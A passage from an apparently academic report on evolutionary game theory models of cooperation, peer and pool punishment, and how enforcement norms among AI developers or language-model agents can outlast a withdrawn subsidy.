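In the two-strategy game, the lasting effect of a subsidy depended only on the share of cooperators it produced. With punishers in the population, it also depends on how the population reached that share. While defectors are common, punishers impose many fines, and each one lowers their own payoff, so they decline relative to cooperators. A subsidy paid to all contributors does not change this payoff gap, because both types receive it. It can only shorten the period during which the gap is large.

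Suppose 90% of developers defect at the start, 5% cooperate and 5% punish. The foundation pays all contributors, whether or not they punish, until almost no defectors are left.

| Subsidy per contributor | Punishers once defectors are gone | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Defection returns |
| 1.2 | About 9% | Defection returns |
| 2.0 | About 25% | Cooperation persists |

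All three subsidies bring about nearly full cooperation, so contributions alone do not distinguish the results. Cooperation survives the end of the subsidy only if the subsidy was above about 1.5. A smaller subsidy raises cooperation more gradually, which gives the punishers more time to die out. Without punishers, the speed of the rise made no difference to the later decline.

The foundation could also pay a small bonus to punishers alone, which would raise their share even when defectors are rare. The next section covers who could pay them afterwards.

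According to *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), theory predicts that norms of punishing defectors are stable once established, but not how they become established. A large enough temporary subsidy could establish them, but as the table shows, it has to work quickly and there must be some punishers at the start.

### Drift, errors and repeated shocks

Once the defectors are gone, punishers and cooperators earn the same payoff, so in a finite population neutral drift can reduce the punishers' share to below 16.7%.

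In a group of ten developers who all contribute, one who starts to defect earns less than the cooperators if at least three of the others are punishers. If five of the ten are punishers at withdrawal, the chance that random copying reduces them to two before it makes all ten punishers is 5/8. If nine are punishers, the chance is 1/8. Drift takes longer in larger populations, roughly in proportion to the number of players.

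*When Punishment Pays* sums up the usual prediction that second-order free riders will invade punishers, making punishment unstable and reducing cooperation. In this model, second-order free riders have no advantage while there are no defectors, so they cannot invade. They still become more common by chance, and everyone keeps cooperating as they do. The change affects cooperation only when a defector appears and too few players are left to fine it.

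Occasional defection makes the punishers' decline systematic. Suppose errors keep defectors at 1% of the population. Punishers then earn 0.008 less than cooperators, so under the replicator equation

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{z}{x} = -0.8y = -0.008.$$

As punishers fall from 90% to 16.7% of contributors, the logarithm of the ratio of punishers to non-punishing contributors drops from 2.20 to −1.61. This takes $3.81/0.008$, or about 480 units of time, and 99% of players keep contributing throughout. Without punishers, cooperation in the linear game fell from 99% to 50% in 11.5 units, so punishers can make cooperation last about 40 times longer.

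The calculation assumes that defectors stay at 1% whatever the number of punishers, that errors turn cooperators and punishers into defectors at the same rate, and that nobody becomes a punisher except by copying one. It also leaves out random drift. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because defectors go on defecting for longer as punishment weakens, so a constant error rate produces more of them. An error rate of about 1.8% of contributors per unit of time gives 1% defectors when 90% of players are punishers, 2.3% when punishers make up half of the contributors, and about 7% when they make up 30%. The remaining punishers lose more payoff when there are more defectors to punish, so their numbers fall faster.

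With a constant error rate, the punishers last about 250 time units instead of 480. Errors also raise the threshold from 16.7% of contributors to about 27%, because below that share they create defectors faster than fines can remove them. The 25% left by the subsidy of 2.0 would be too few. A funder who wants cooperation to last has to leave enough punishers above the 16.7% threshold to allow for how often people make mistakes.

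Larger shocks reduce the share of punishers in the same way. Suppose half of the contributors are punishers and new defectors replace a fifth of all players. Fines drive the defectors out, but by then only 42% of contributors are punishers. After a second shock of the same size, the figure is 29%. A third shock ends cooperation, even though punishers still make up 24% of the population right after it. That share is above the threshold for resisting a rare defector, but with 20% defectors to fine, it falls too far before the defectors are gone.

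Contributors who do not punish may not be committed to cooperating. In Vilela Mendes (2025), *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, reciprocators always work and punish, while self-interested players choose how much of the time to shirk. When there are enough reciprocators, the self-interested players choose not to shirk. Both types then earn the same, so a range of mixtures is only marginally stable and the self-interested type never disappears. If reciprocators become too few, every self-interested player can start shirking at once, without defection having to spread by copying, so cooperation would probably collapse faster than in the replicator model above. Similarly, a developer that has shared every finding for ten years might stop as soon as nobody could penalise it.

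The model also allows only defectors to be punished. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, Rand and Nowak allowed every possible form of punishment, including defectors punishing contributors, and found that punishment no longer increased cooperation. Sethi and Somanathan say that adding strategies such as punishing only cooperators leaves their conclusions essentially unchanged. But they ask whether an established population of cooperators and enforcers can resist a few invaders, while Rand and Nowak ask which strategies selection favours. After a withdrawal, the first question matters more, at least until a large shock.

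### When newcomers replenish the punishers

Punishers need not disappear if new ones keep appearing. Biologists would call this mutation. Among developers, it could mean that a firm starts punishing without copying anyone, for example because its new management believes in it.

Sethi and Somanathan tested this numerically. In each unit of time, newcomers replace a small fraction of the players, with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and enforcers among them. With 0.5% of players replaced, the population settles at about 56% cooperators, 44% enforcers and 0.1% defectors. With 5% replaced, the mixture is almost the same, but with 0.9% defectors. Both states are asymptotically stable, so the share of enforcers no longer drifts. But if all the newcomers are defectors, cooperation is no longer stable.

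In the public goods game used here, an equal split of newcomers among the three types is not quite enough to sustain the punishers. If cooperators and defectors arrive in equal numbers, at least 37% of newcomers must be punishers. An equal split would be enough if each fine cost the punisher 0.15 instead of 0.2. Sethi and Somanathan's example works because each punishment costs the defector eight times as much as it costs the enforcer, compared with three times as much here.

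The rate of arrival makes no difference as long as it is low, since more newcomers bring in more punishers but also more defectors for them to fine. The mix of newcomers does matter, so a funder could ask who is likely to enter the industry after the programme ends. If new firms usually start by copying the typical contributor, which helps with evaluations but penalises no one, arrivals will speed up the loss of punishers.

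### Pool punishment and third parties

Suppose pool punishers pay dues of 0.1 per unit of time into a fund whose fines are as effective as those of peer punishers. The payoff gap between punishers and cooperators is then

$$f_P - f_C = -0.1$$

at every level of defection. The punishers' share falls from 90% to 16.7% in about 38 units, compared with 480 for peer punishers who face 1% defectors. Even if nobody ever makes a mistake, the decline is just as fast.

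No mix of cooperators and pool punishers is stable, because a cooperator who stops paying into the punishment fund always gains. Once the fund is too small to deter defectors, they take over. Universal defection is then the only stable state, unless something also penalises those who stop paying. Pool punishment costs its supporters less than peer punishment only when defection is common (above 12.5% with these numbers), so they have a reason to stop paying once the fund has made defection rare.

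Sethi and Somanathan see the same difficulty. Their result requires that enforcement has no fixed cost, and they note that if no state collects the money to hire guards, people can free ride again. Some Kumaun villages still paid watchmen from a voluntary fund. Sethi and Somanathan argue that such a fund can last if villagers punish those who do not pay into it, provided that the punishment is severe enough and villagers can see who has paid without effort or expense. But this brings back peer punishment at a higher level. While everybody pays into the fund, villagers who would punish non-payers earn the same as those who would not, so the share of punishers can drift as before.

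A third party outside the group has even less reason to punish. Suppose the same five developers work together repeatedly, and a fine can lead a defector to contribute in the next round. Each member gains 0.6 from that contribution, including the punisher, who paid 0.2 to impose the fine. The punisher comes out ahead on average if the fine has more than a one-in-three chance of working, but would gain more if someone else imposed it. A third party also pays 0.2 but gains nothing, even if the fine works.

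In the replicator model, a peer punisher has as little to gain from reforming a defector as an outsider does, because players join new groups at random from a very large population and the benefit goes to strangers. The difference between peer and outsider does matter among a few developers who deal with each other for years. An outside auditor with no stake in the findings would need a salary, a legal duty or concern for its reputation to motivate it, and the salary may stop when the programme ends.

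### Fixation and stochastic stability in small populations

For a handful of developers, long-run behaviour depends on chance as well as on payoffs. Fixation is the takeover of an entire population by a single player's new strategy. Let $h_i$ be the payoff advantage of that strategy over the old one when $i$ of the $M$ players use it, and let $\beta$ again measure how strongly payoffs influence copying under the Fermi rule. Wang and colleagues give the probability of fixation as

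$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M-1} \exp\left(-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{j} h_i\right)}.$$

If the strategies earn the same, every $h_i$ is zero and $\rho = 1/M$. If players rarely try new strategies, the three states to compare are all cooperators, all defectors and all punishers. The fixation probabilities determine how often the population moves from one state to another, and therefore how much time it spends in each.

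For ten developers in groups of five, with $\beta = 1$ and no outside incentive, the probabilities are as follows.

| One new | Among nine | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperators | 49% |
| Defector | Punishers | 0.2% |
| Cooperator | Punishers | 10% |
| Punisher | Cooperators | 10% |
| Punisher | Defectors | 1.7% |
| Cooperator | Defectors | 0.1% |

Defectors almost never take over a population of punishers directly. Usually, cooperators who don't punish first replace the punishers by neutral drift, and defectors then replace the cooperators, who have no defence against them. Over the long run, the ten developers defect 81% of the time, punish 16% and cooperate without punishing 3%. They therefore contribute 19% of the time, compared with 0.25% when punishment is impossible. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise states that defectors prevail in the standard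 punishment model when everybody has to take part.

As with subsidies, the long-run average is a poor guide to the first decades after withdrawal. If all ten developers are punishers when the programme ends, it takes on average about 27 trials of new strategies before everyone defects. In each trial, one developer switches at random to one of the other two strategies. With one trial every five years, cooperation would last more than 130 years, or about 40 years if all ten started as cooperators. In the two-strategy game, with a new defector every five years, it lasted about ten years. Defection still dominates the long-run average because a population of defectors goes through about 113 trials before another strategy takes over. These figures assume that trials are so rare that one strategy always takes over before the next trial. If developers try new strategies more often, cooperators and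 punishers will usually coexist, and a defector may arrive when there are fewer than three punishers.

Wang and colleagues derive simple formulas for when payoffs only weakly influence copying. In a population of 100 with the same game and $\beta = 0.01$, these give 38% punishers, 34% defectors and 29% cooperators. Punishers are more common than cooperators, even though cooperators never earn less, because cooperators lose far more to defectors, and this outweighs the little they save by not punishing. With only ten players, defection is again the most common state, by a narrow margin.

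A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as random disturbances become vanishingly rare. In the example with ten developers, the share of time spent in universal defection approaches 100% as both trials and the copying of lower earners become very rare. This is because moving from defectors to punishers requires several switches to a lower-earning strategy, which become ever less likely, while moving from punishers to cooperators still requires only drift.

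Sethi and Somanathan expected random disturbances to matter little on a human time scale, because jumps between stable states are very rare when payoffs depend on the whole population. Their argument holds for jumps that payoffs work against, but not for changes in the proportions of cooperators and punishers, which can happen without any resistance.

Leaving out the cooperators makes enforcement look much more secure. With only defectors and punishers, the ten developers would spend 88% of their time as punishers, instead of 16%. The same caution applies to a result in *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which considers agents that may share their output with humans. Its "pragmatic" norm enforcers share and enforce only when they are a large enough majority, and otherwise behave like selfish agents. This protects them from losses due to enforcement while they are few. Under certain conditions,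 as mutation becomes very rare, a population of these enforcers and selfish agents spends at least half its time near the state in which all are enforcers. The proof covers only these two types, so it does not rule out drift towards a third type that shares but never enforces.

### Peer punishment, peer reward and an institution together

Players may also reward each other. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders together, with an institution that can pay or fine any of the four types.

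Players meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two contributors earn $R$ each and two defectors earn $P$ each. When a contributor meets a defector, the contributor earns $S$ and the defector $T$, with $T > R > P > S$. Punishers pay $\varepsilon_P$ to take $\delta_P$ from a defecting partner. Rewarders pay $\varepsilon_R$ to give $\delta_R$ to a contributing partner. If $w$ is the share of rewarders, the average payoffs are

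$$\Pi_C = R - (R-S)y + \delta_R w, \qquad \Pi_D = T - (T-P)y - \delta_P z,$$

$$\Pi_{SP} = \Pi_C - \varepsilon_P y, \qquad \Pi_{SR} = \Pi_C - \varepsilon_R(1-y).$$

The institution adds an amount $\theta_i$ to the payoff of every player of type $i$, and a negative $\theta_i$ is a fine. Writing $s_i$ for the share of type $i$ and $\bar\Pi$ for the average payoff including these amounts, the replicator equation is

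$$\dot{s}_i = s_i\left(\Pi_i + \theta_i - \bar\Pi\right).$$

Setting all four $\theta_i$ to zero models withdrawal. Punishers then earn less than cooperators whenever there are defectors, and rewarders earn less than cooperators whenever there are contributors. The four types cannot all coexist in equilibrium, because they would have to earn the same, which would require both that nobody defects and that everybody does.

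| Population | Fate without the institution |
|---|---|
| Only defectors | Always stable |
| Cooperators and punishers | Resist defectors if $z > (T-R)/\delta_P$, but their shares can drift |
| Only cooperators | Defectors take over |
| Only rewarders | Cooperators or, if rewards are weak, defectors take over |
| Defectors and punishers | At most an unstable balance |
| All four types | No equilibrium |

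If cooperators are present at the start, rewarders always die out. Their numbers fall relative to cooperators as long as anyone contributes, and if nobody contributes, there are no rewarders left. The population ends up as either all defectors or a mixture of cooperators and punishers, the same two possible outcomes as without peer reward. Peer rewards, like outside subsidies, cost the most when everyone contributes, whereas peer punishment then costs nothing.

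The mixture of cooperators and punishers can survive only if the fine $\delta_P$ exceeds $T-R$, the extra payoff from defecting against a contributor. Nguyen and colleagues use $R = 3$, $T = 5$, $S = 0$ and $P = 1$ in their simulations, so the fine must exceed 2. With a fine of 3, at least two-thirds of the population must be punishers. That share is much higher than in the public goods example, where defecting is less tempting and four partners can fine each defector.

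The institution's choice of whom to pay therefore affects what happens after it leaves. When there are few defectors, punishers become more common relative to cooperators if $\theta_{SP}$ is larger than $\theta_C$, and less common if it is smaller. In one set of examples, the institution pays cooperators 1 and either gives punishers and rewarders one-twelfth or takes that amount from them. Almost every starting point then leads towards a population of cooperators alone, which defectors can invade once the payment ends. If the institution instead pays punishers one-twelfth and plain cooperators nothing, a population of only punishers is stable, as is a population of only defectors. When that payment ends, the punishers can still hold off defectors if their fines are large enough, but cooperators can replace them by drift.

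The second policy spends far less on each player and leaves the population better protected, but it works only if punishers can become established. The population may first need a larger incentive against defection to reach the cooperative basin. Fining defectors is probably the safer way to provide it, because fines don't put punishers at a disadvantage as payments to plain cooperators do.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulate 10,000 players on a square grid, each of whom plays with four neighbours. Neighbours can form clusters, which sometimes protects strategies that would die out in a mixed population. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* reports that such local interaction alone can solve the second-order free-rider problem. In the newer simulations, however, defectors persist in every case without an institution. All four types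 coexist when peer incentives reduce the giver's payoff only slightly and strongly affect the recipient's, and defectors take over when the incentives greatly reduce the giver's payoff and have little effect on the recipient's. Rewarders can therefore survive on the grid, unlike in the replicator model.

When each peer incentive costs 0.6 to give and is worth 0.4 or 1 to the recipient, cooperation falls to almost zero whichever types the institution pays or fines. The institution's choice of target matters only when the incentive is worth 3, which matches the condition in the mixed population, where fines below 2 cannot protect contributors. At 3, paying plain cooperators 1 each leaves cooperation no higher than it is without an institution, while paying punishers raises it. Fining punishers reduces cooperation to nearly zero. Fining defectors is the best of the penalties, but cooperation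 still declines throughout the run and ends at less than a third of its initial level.

All these runs begin with equal numbers of the four types, so only a quarter of the players are punishers. A programme that had paid punishers for years would leave many more of them when it was withdrawn, and on the grid they might last longer than punishers do in the simulations without an institution.

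## What can pay the enforcers once outside money stops

Without outside support, punishers earn $0.8y$ less than cooperators, where $y$ is the share of defectors. Enforcement can outlast a subsidy only if the game itself rewards punishers, penalises contributors who do not punish, or brings punishers back after they have died out. The examples below again use groups of five, a net cost of cooperating of 0.4, and fines that take 0.6 from a defector and cost the punisher 0.2.

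### Letting players leave

Hauert and colleagues proposed in 2007 that punishment can establish itself if players are free to stay out of the game. According to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, staying out must yield a higher payoff than taking part when everyone defects, and a lower one when cooperation is widespread. As in Sasaki's voluntary scheme, players leave when defectors take over and contributors later re-enter, but here some of the returning players may be punishers.

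Suppose each of the ten developers from the previous section can leave the evaluation scheme and earn 0.5. Over the long run, they divide their time as follows.

| State of the population | Nobody can leave | Leaving pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All defect | 81% | 19% |
| All punish | 16% | 55% |
| All cooperate without punishing | 3% | 16% |
| All stay outside | – | 10% |

Players who can stay out contribute 70% of the time instead of 19%, although they rarely stay out. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also reports that the players who stay out are few but essential to maintaining cooperation.

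Punishers still drift away when the exit is available. Starting from ten punishers, universal defection arrives after about 41 trials of new strategies, compared with 27 without the exit, but only because a third of the trials are now harmless attempts to leave. The exit does shorten universal defection, from 113 trials to about 7. Once outside money stops, a voluntary scheme would therefore still fail at some point, but it could recover without a new subsidy. Until it recovered, it would produce nothing, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* identifies as the drawback of withdrawing from cooperation.

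Rand and Nowak object that punishment no longer helps once players can also punish contributors. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, they found that selection favours substantial levels of this antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions. Their objection is especially strong here because the recovery depends on a few contributors entering an empty scheme. The first contributor to enter has no partners and earns no more than those outside, so even a small fine from an outsider would put it at a disadvantage. A scheme can limit which fines are allowed, but then somebody has to enforce the limit.

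The standard model also assumes that people who leave have no effect on those who stay. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, drop this assumption. Each player who leaves earns $a$ and changes the total value of the public good by $e$. A departing developer might leave useful testing tools behind, which makes $e$ positive, or hire away the best evaluators, which makes it negative. For groups of five and a contribution of 1, their conditions for pairwise contests amount to

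$$0.6e < a < r - 1 + 0.6e.$$

A payoff for leaving below this range is too small to draw players away from a scheme full of defectors, and one above it is too large for punishers to win players back. When $r = 3$ and departures don't affect those who stay, the range runs from 0 to 2. If each departure adds 1 to the public good, the range runs from 0.6 to 2.6, so a payoff of 0.5 is now too small. In Song and colleagues' calculations, the share of punishers then falls from 86% to zero and everyone defects. This happens because departures also benefit the defectors who stay, so they no longer have a reason to leave.

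The formula is only a rough guide to harmful departures. With $e = -1$ and an exit worth 1, which is inside the range, 85% of the long-run population stays outside and only 13% are punishers, because contributors seldom manage to re-enter. Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 random parameter combinations and found that punishers almost always die out when leaving carries a penalty. A funder that penalizes exit to preserve a voluntary scheme may therefore remove what allows the scheme to recover.

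### A fund that fines those who do not pay into it

Members gain by no longer paying into a punishment fund, so the direct remedy is to fine those who stop. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* summarises a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and co-authors, which predicts that players use pool punishment only if it also punishes contributors who do not pay for it. When both pool and peer punishment are available, pool punishment prevails if non-payers are fined; otherwise, peer punishment is more common. Matjaž Perc reaches a similar conclusion in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012).

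Keep the dues of 0.1 from the earlier example, but let the fund fine non-payers as heavily as defectors, so that each loses $2.4z$, where $z$ is the share of players who pay dues. The payoff gaps become

$$f_P - f_C = 2.4z - 0.1, \qquad f_P - f_D = 2.4z - 0.5.$$

Once those who pay exceed 4% of the population, they now do better than contributors who do not pay, and above 21% they also do better than defectors. A population in which everyone pays is asymptotically stable, so it recovers from small disturbances instead of drifting. The fine for non-payment can also be much smaller. When nearly everyone pays, it only has to exceed the dues.

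In the same model, fining non-payers does little to support peer punishment, probably because a contributor who would never punish looks the same as one who would when nobody defects. An unpaid yearly bill is visible even then.

Dues to the fund are a permanent cost. Dues of 0.1 reduce everyone's payoff from 2 to 1.9 even if nobody ever defects, and Sigmund and co-authors' model predicts a substantial loss of efficiency. *The Effect of Incentives and Meta-incentives on the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a cheaper arrangement without a fund. Players who reward or punish contributions automatically do the same for others' rewards and punishments, and they pay only when there is someone to reward or punish. But the model excludes players who respond only to contributions, and these third-order free riders would destabilise cooperation again. A fund avoids this problem because one payment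 covers both kinds of fine.

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, treats the punishment fund as a public good in its own right and finds that punishment can evolve without any of the usual supporting mechanisms. A temporary subsidy may help with the separate problem of starting a fund. In a model by Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, a matching fund that rewards cooperation leads a population of defectors to pool punishment, and the rewards disappear during the transition, though they must also reach those who pay for punishment. That outcome is close to what a foundation would want from a subsidy, provided that the remaining punishers can fine non-payers.

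Members may not want such a fund, since it can fine them too. Christian Hilbe and co-authors studied this choice in 2014 with a model and an experiment. When people could move freely between two communities, they tended to choose the one that didn't fine non-payers, but when they had to vote once and accept the majority's decision, they chose the one that did. For developers, this suggests adopting binding rules while the foundation is still paying, because members who can later switch to a more lenient scheme may leave one by one.

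### Reputation and threats

Punishing others need not leave the punisher worse off. In 2004 Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd proposed a model in which people who contribute to a public good also help each other individually, but refuse to help anyone who did not contribute. A person who refuses keeps what they would have given, so nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others.

Suppose each developer needs help once per round, perhaps the loan of a specialist after an incident. Giving help lowers the giver's payoff by 0.3 and raises the receiver's by 0.8. Among developers who refuse to help defectors, a contributor gains 0.5 from exchanging help, while a defector saves 0.4 by not contributing and gets no help, so contributing gives the higher payoff. In general, the net gain from mutual help has to exceed the net loss from contributing.

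A developer who helps everyone loses 0.3 for each defector it helps, so those who refuse to help defectors earn $0.3y$ more. A steady trickle of defectors therefore increases the refusers' share, whereas under peer punishment it reduces the enforcers' share. When there are no defectors, both strategies earn the same, so the refusers' share can still drift. Drift also does more damage in this example, because a defector comes out ahead unless at least 87.5% of potential helpers refuse it.

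An observer who sees only that an enforcer refused to help someone may take the enforcer for a selfish player and refuse to help the enforcer in turn. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a systematic search in which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight reputation norms that keep cooperation stable despite mistakes. Under all eight, a person with a good reputation keeps it after withholding help from someone with a bad one. Observers therefore need to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the enforcer did.

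Cimpeanu and Han (2020), in *Making an Example*, object that reputation works only if people know who did what, which is unrealistic in very large societies. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, sees a similar problem with AI agents, because their operators can copy them, replace them or run them under changing identities. He would instead hold identifiable people and organisations accountable. The few companies that build advanced AI are easy to identify, but outsiders would probably find it harder to tell whether their evaluations are thorough or superficial.

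Cimpeanu and Han's own proposal is that punishers advertise each punishment. Some defectors take the warning and cooperate with these punishers, but continue to exploit everyone else. In their main example, a player earns 1 from mutual cooperation and −1 from cooperating with a defector, and both punishing and advertising cost 1. If $d_f$ is the share of defectors who heed the warning and $d$ the share who do not, advertising punishers and plain cooperators differ in payoff by

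$$f_P - f_C = 2d_f - 2d.$$

Punishers therefore earn more than second-order free riders whenever most defectors heed the warning, because these defectors treat punishers better than they treat others. If plain cooperators become common by drift, defectors who heed warnings can invade by exploiting them, which restores the punishers' advantage. The mechanism fails if the warning does not reach future partners. The formula also leaves out the first encounter, when even a fearful defector has not yet seen a warning. This omission makes no difference in an infinite population but could in a group of ten.

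### Copying what most others do

People may copy common behaviour as well as profitable behaviour. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2001 that even a weak tendency of this kind can preserve costly punishment. Let $u$ be the share of punishers among contributors and $\alpha$ the strength of conformity. A simple way to add it to the replicator equation is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{u}{1-u} = -0.8y + \alpha(2u-1).$$

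With 1% defectors, the payoff disadvantage of punishing is 0.008. If nearly all contributors punish, conformity stronger than 0.008 is enough to keep them punishing. Without any punishment, conformity would have to be stronger than 0.4, fifty times as much, to keep people contributing. Henrich and Boyd extended the argument to punishing people who do not punish, and to further levels of punishment beyond that. Violations become rarer at each level, so the payoff disadvantage of punishing shrinks until conformity outweighs it.

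But conformity favours whatever is already common. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1% defectors, punishers increase only if they make up more than 58% of contributors. The subsidy of 2.0 in the previous section left punishers at 25%, which was enough to deter a rare defector, but conformity would speed up their decline. A funder relying on conformity would have to make punishment the usual practice before leaving.

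Punishment also has to be visible. If nobody has broken the rules for years, new firms see others contribute but never see anyone punished, so they may learn to contribute without learning to punish. Public commitments to penalise defectors could help, if others believe them.

### Waiting for enough other enforcers

A lone punisher among four defectors contributes at a loss and then bears the cost of fining all four. Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) proposed that punishers avoid these losses by coordinating. They first signal, at a cost, that they are willing to punish, and act only if enough others in the group signal too.

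Imagine a pledge that costs a developer 0.01 per round to sign. Signatories contribute and impose fines only if at least three of the five developers in their group have signed. Otherwise they behave like defectors. If $z$ is the share of signatories and everyone else defects, their payoff advantage is

$$f_P - f_D = 2.4z^2 - 0.4z^4 - 0.01.$$

Signatories spread once they exceed about 6.5% of the population, compared with 37.5% for punishers who always act. A temporary subsidy would therefore need to establish far fewer signatories than unconditional punishers before they could spread without it.

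The threshold also deters some second-order free riding. Some developers contribute whenever a pledge is in force but never sign one. They save 0.01 per round, but when a group is one signature short of the three it needs, their refusal to sign means the whole group produces nothing. A population of these developers and signatories settles at about 97% signatories, and neither payoffs nor drift easily push it far from there.

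A developer can still sign, contribute and then leave others to impose the fines. It earns as much as an honest signatory when nobody defects and more when somebody does, so the original problem returns unless someone checks that signatories enforce the pledge. A broader objection is that a coalition of defectors can coordinate too. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows all possible strategies, including punishment of contributors, and finds that coordinated punishment can still emerge, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

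### Refusing to trade: "Interactive Alignment"

In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang examines enforcement without fines. Agents grow either barley or hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. They can see each other's principles before deciding whether to trade, and enforcers punish by refusing to trade. Afterwards, each agent sends a share $s$ of its beer to humans and uses the rest to acquire new farms, which inherit its principles.

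This setting is harder than the public goods game because the agents get no benefit from what they give to humans. Even a population of only sharers doesn't grow any faster by sharing.

Chassang first considers enforcement of finite depth. Some agents trade only with those who share, others trade only with agents who follow that rule, and so on up to a highest rule. None of these rules is evolutionarily stable. Nobody checks whether others obey the highest rule in use, so an agent can drop it without being punished and may gain trading partners. The next rule down then becomes the highest and can be dropped in the same way, until no rule is left.

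A recursive rule has no top level of enforcement, because its followers refuse to trade with anyone who does not follow the same rule, including the requirement to refuse. Following a weaker version of the rule is therefore a violation, and a rare deviant finds almost nobody to trade with. Under the replicator equation, a population of such enforcers recovers from small invasions.

It does not survive repeated mutations as well. If selfish agents make up a share $u$ of the population, they earn $u$, because they can trade only with each other. Enforcers trade among themselves but give part of the output away, so they earn $(1-s)(1-u)$. With $s = 0.5$, selfish agents do better as soon as they exceed one-third of the population, whereas enforcers need two-thirds. In a finite population of $M$ agents, Chassang derives the chance that one mutant takes over as

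$$\rho_{S} = (2-s)^{-(M-1)}, \qquad \rho_{E} = \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{M-1}$$

for a selfish agent among enforcers and an enforcer among selfish agents. With ten agents and $s = 0.5$, these are 2.6% and 0.005%. If mutations in both directions are equally common but very rare, the population spends only 0.2% of its time as enforcers, and this share falls towards zero as the population grows. Recursive enforcement is therefore not stochastically stable, although it is stable against any small invasion.

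The proposed repair is the pragmatic enforcement described in the previous section, which agents suspend when there are too few pragmatic enforcers. With $s = 0.5$, they may begin to share only when they make up at least two-thirds of the population. They then never earn less than selfish agents, so only chance can displace them. Chassang's numerical calculation with 30 farms includes the type missing from the proof, agents who share without enforcing, and pragmatic enforcement again does much better than the alternatives. However, the results give only the combined proportion of enforcers and unconditional sharers, so they do not show how many enforcers remain.

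Chassang then tested the idea with language-model agents. Each of 100 farms had a short written list of principles, which OpenAI's gpt-6-luna applied in every decision and revised after every round. All farms in a run began with the same list, and no outside body rewarded or fined them. The runs therefore resemble a programme that ends with every member acting as an enforcer. The results below are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds each.

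| Initial principles | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, trade with anyone | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Trade only with those who share | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Recursive enforcement gave humans a larger share of the beer, but the refused trades cut production so much that humans received about the same amount as under the simpler rule. Pragmatic enforcement gave them about a quarter more. Runs with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open-weight model, produced the same ranking.

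Sharing declined in all four treatments, and in the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. For most agents, revisions gradually weakened their principles, made them conditional, or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew well. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it, so the assumption of equal mutation in both directions was too favourable. The simulations also replaced farms rapidly, at 40 per round, to save money, so their timescale is a poor guide to how long a real norm would last.

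The written version of pragmatic enforcement also departed from the theory. Agents saw the average share of beer given in the previous round instead of the number of enforcers, and were told to keep sharing 30% with partners who did not share. This imperfect signal was enough to improve results, which is encouraging. But Chassang still relies on agents seeing each other's principles, and he notes that it may be hard to verify that an agent applies its published principles to every decision. He suggests making trade depend on observed choices instead, and training agents to recognise misconduct, preserve evidence of it and report it. For AI developers, pragmatic enforcement would mean suspending costly commitments when too many rivals ignore them. This lets the enforcers survive, but nobody benefits from the commitments while they are suspended.

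### Readable strategies and rival norms

Glass takes transparency further with a game in which each player writes down a strategy in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and, after considering the other player's strategy, either keeps everything or splits it equally. The recipient can do nothing in that round, but the roles reverse in another. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, works out what each text implies. Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies, with all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient.

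He measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so extra units are worth less to a player who already has many. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. A player can therefore share with five others without a net loss if that persuades one more player to share with it.

Players who share with everyone are the second-order free riders here. Without defectors they do as well as anyone, but a future defector could exploit them. A strategy called Cooperation coalition penalises them by sharing with conditional cooperators and taking from both defectors and players who support defectors. Glass proves that if conditional cooperators and this strategy are both present, a player who shares with everyone earns at least 3.43 less than the conditional cooperators. This difference stops neutral drift towards unconditional sharing.

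Every penalty this enforcer imposes also leaves it 0.68 better off, so it benefits from a broad definition of guilt. It took from the pure defector and five other strategies, although only one of those five would have shared with the pure defector. Two other language models agreed with Claude on 96% and 97.5% of the decisions, and they disagreed only on second-order judgements of this kind.

A second norm, Chivalry, deals with the same weakness differently. Its followers treat each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so they penalise those who exploit the generous. The two norms agree about defectors, but followers of Cooperation coalition also take from unconditional sharers. Chivalry's followers therefore take from them, and they take in return. Two rounds between followers of the two norms destroy about 40% of the value that mutual sharing would have produced.

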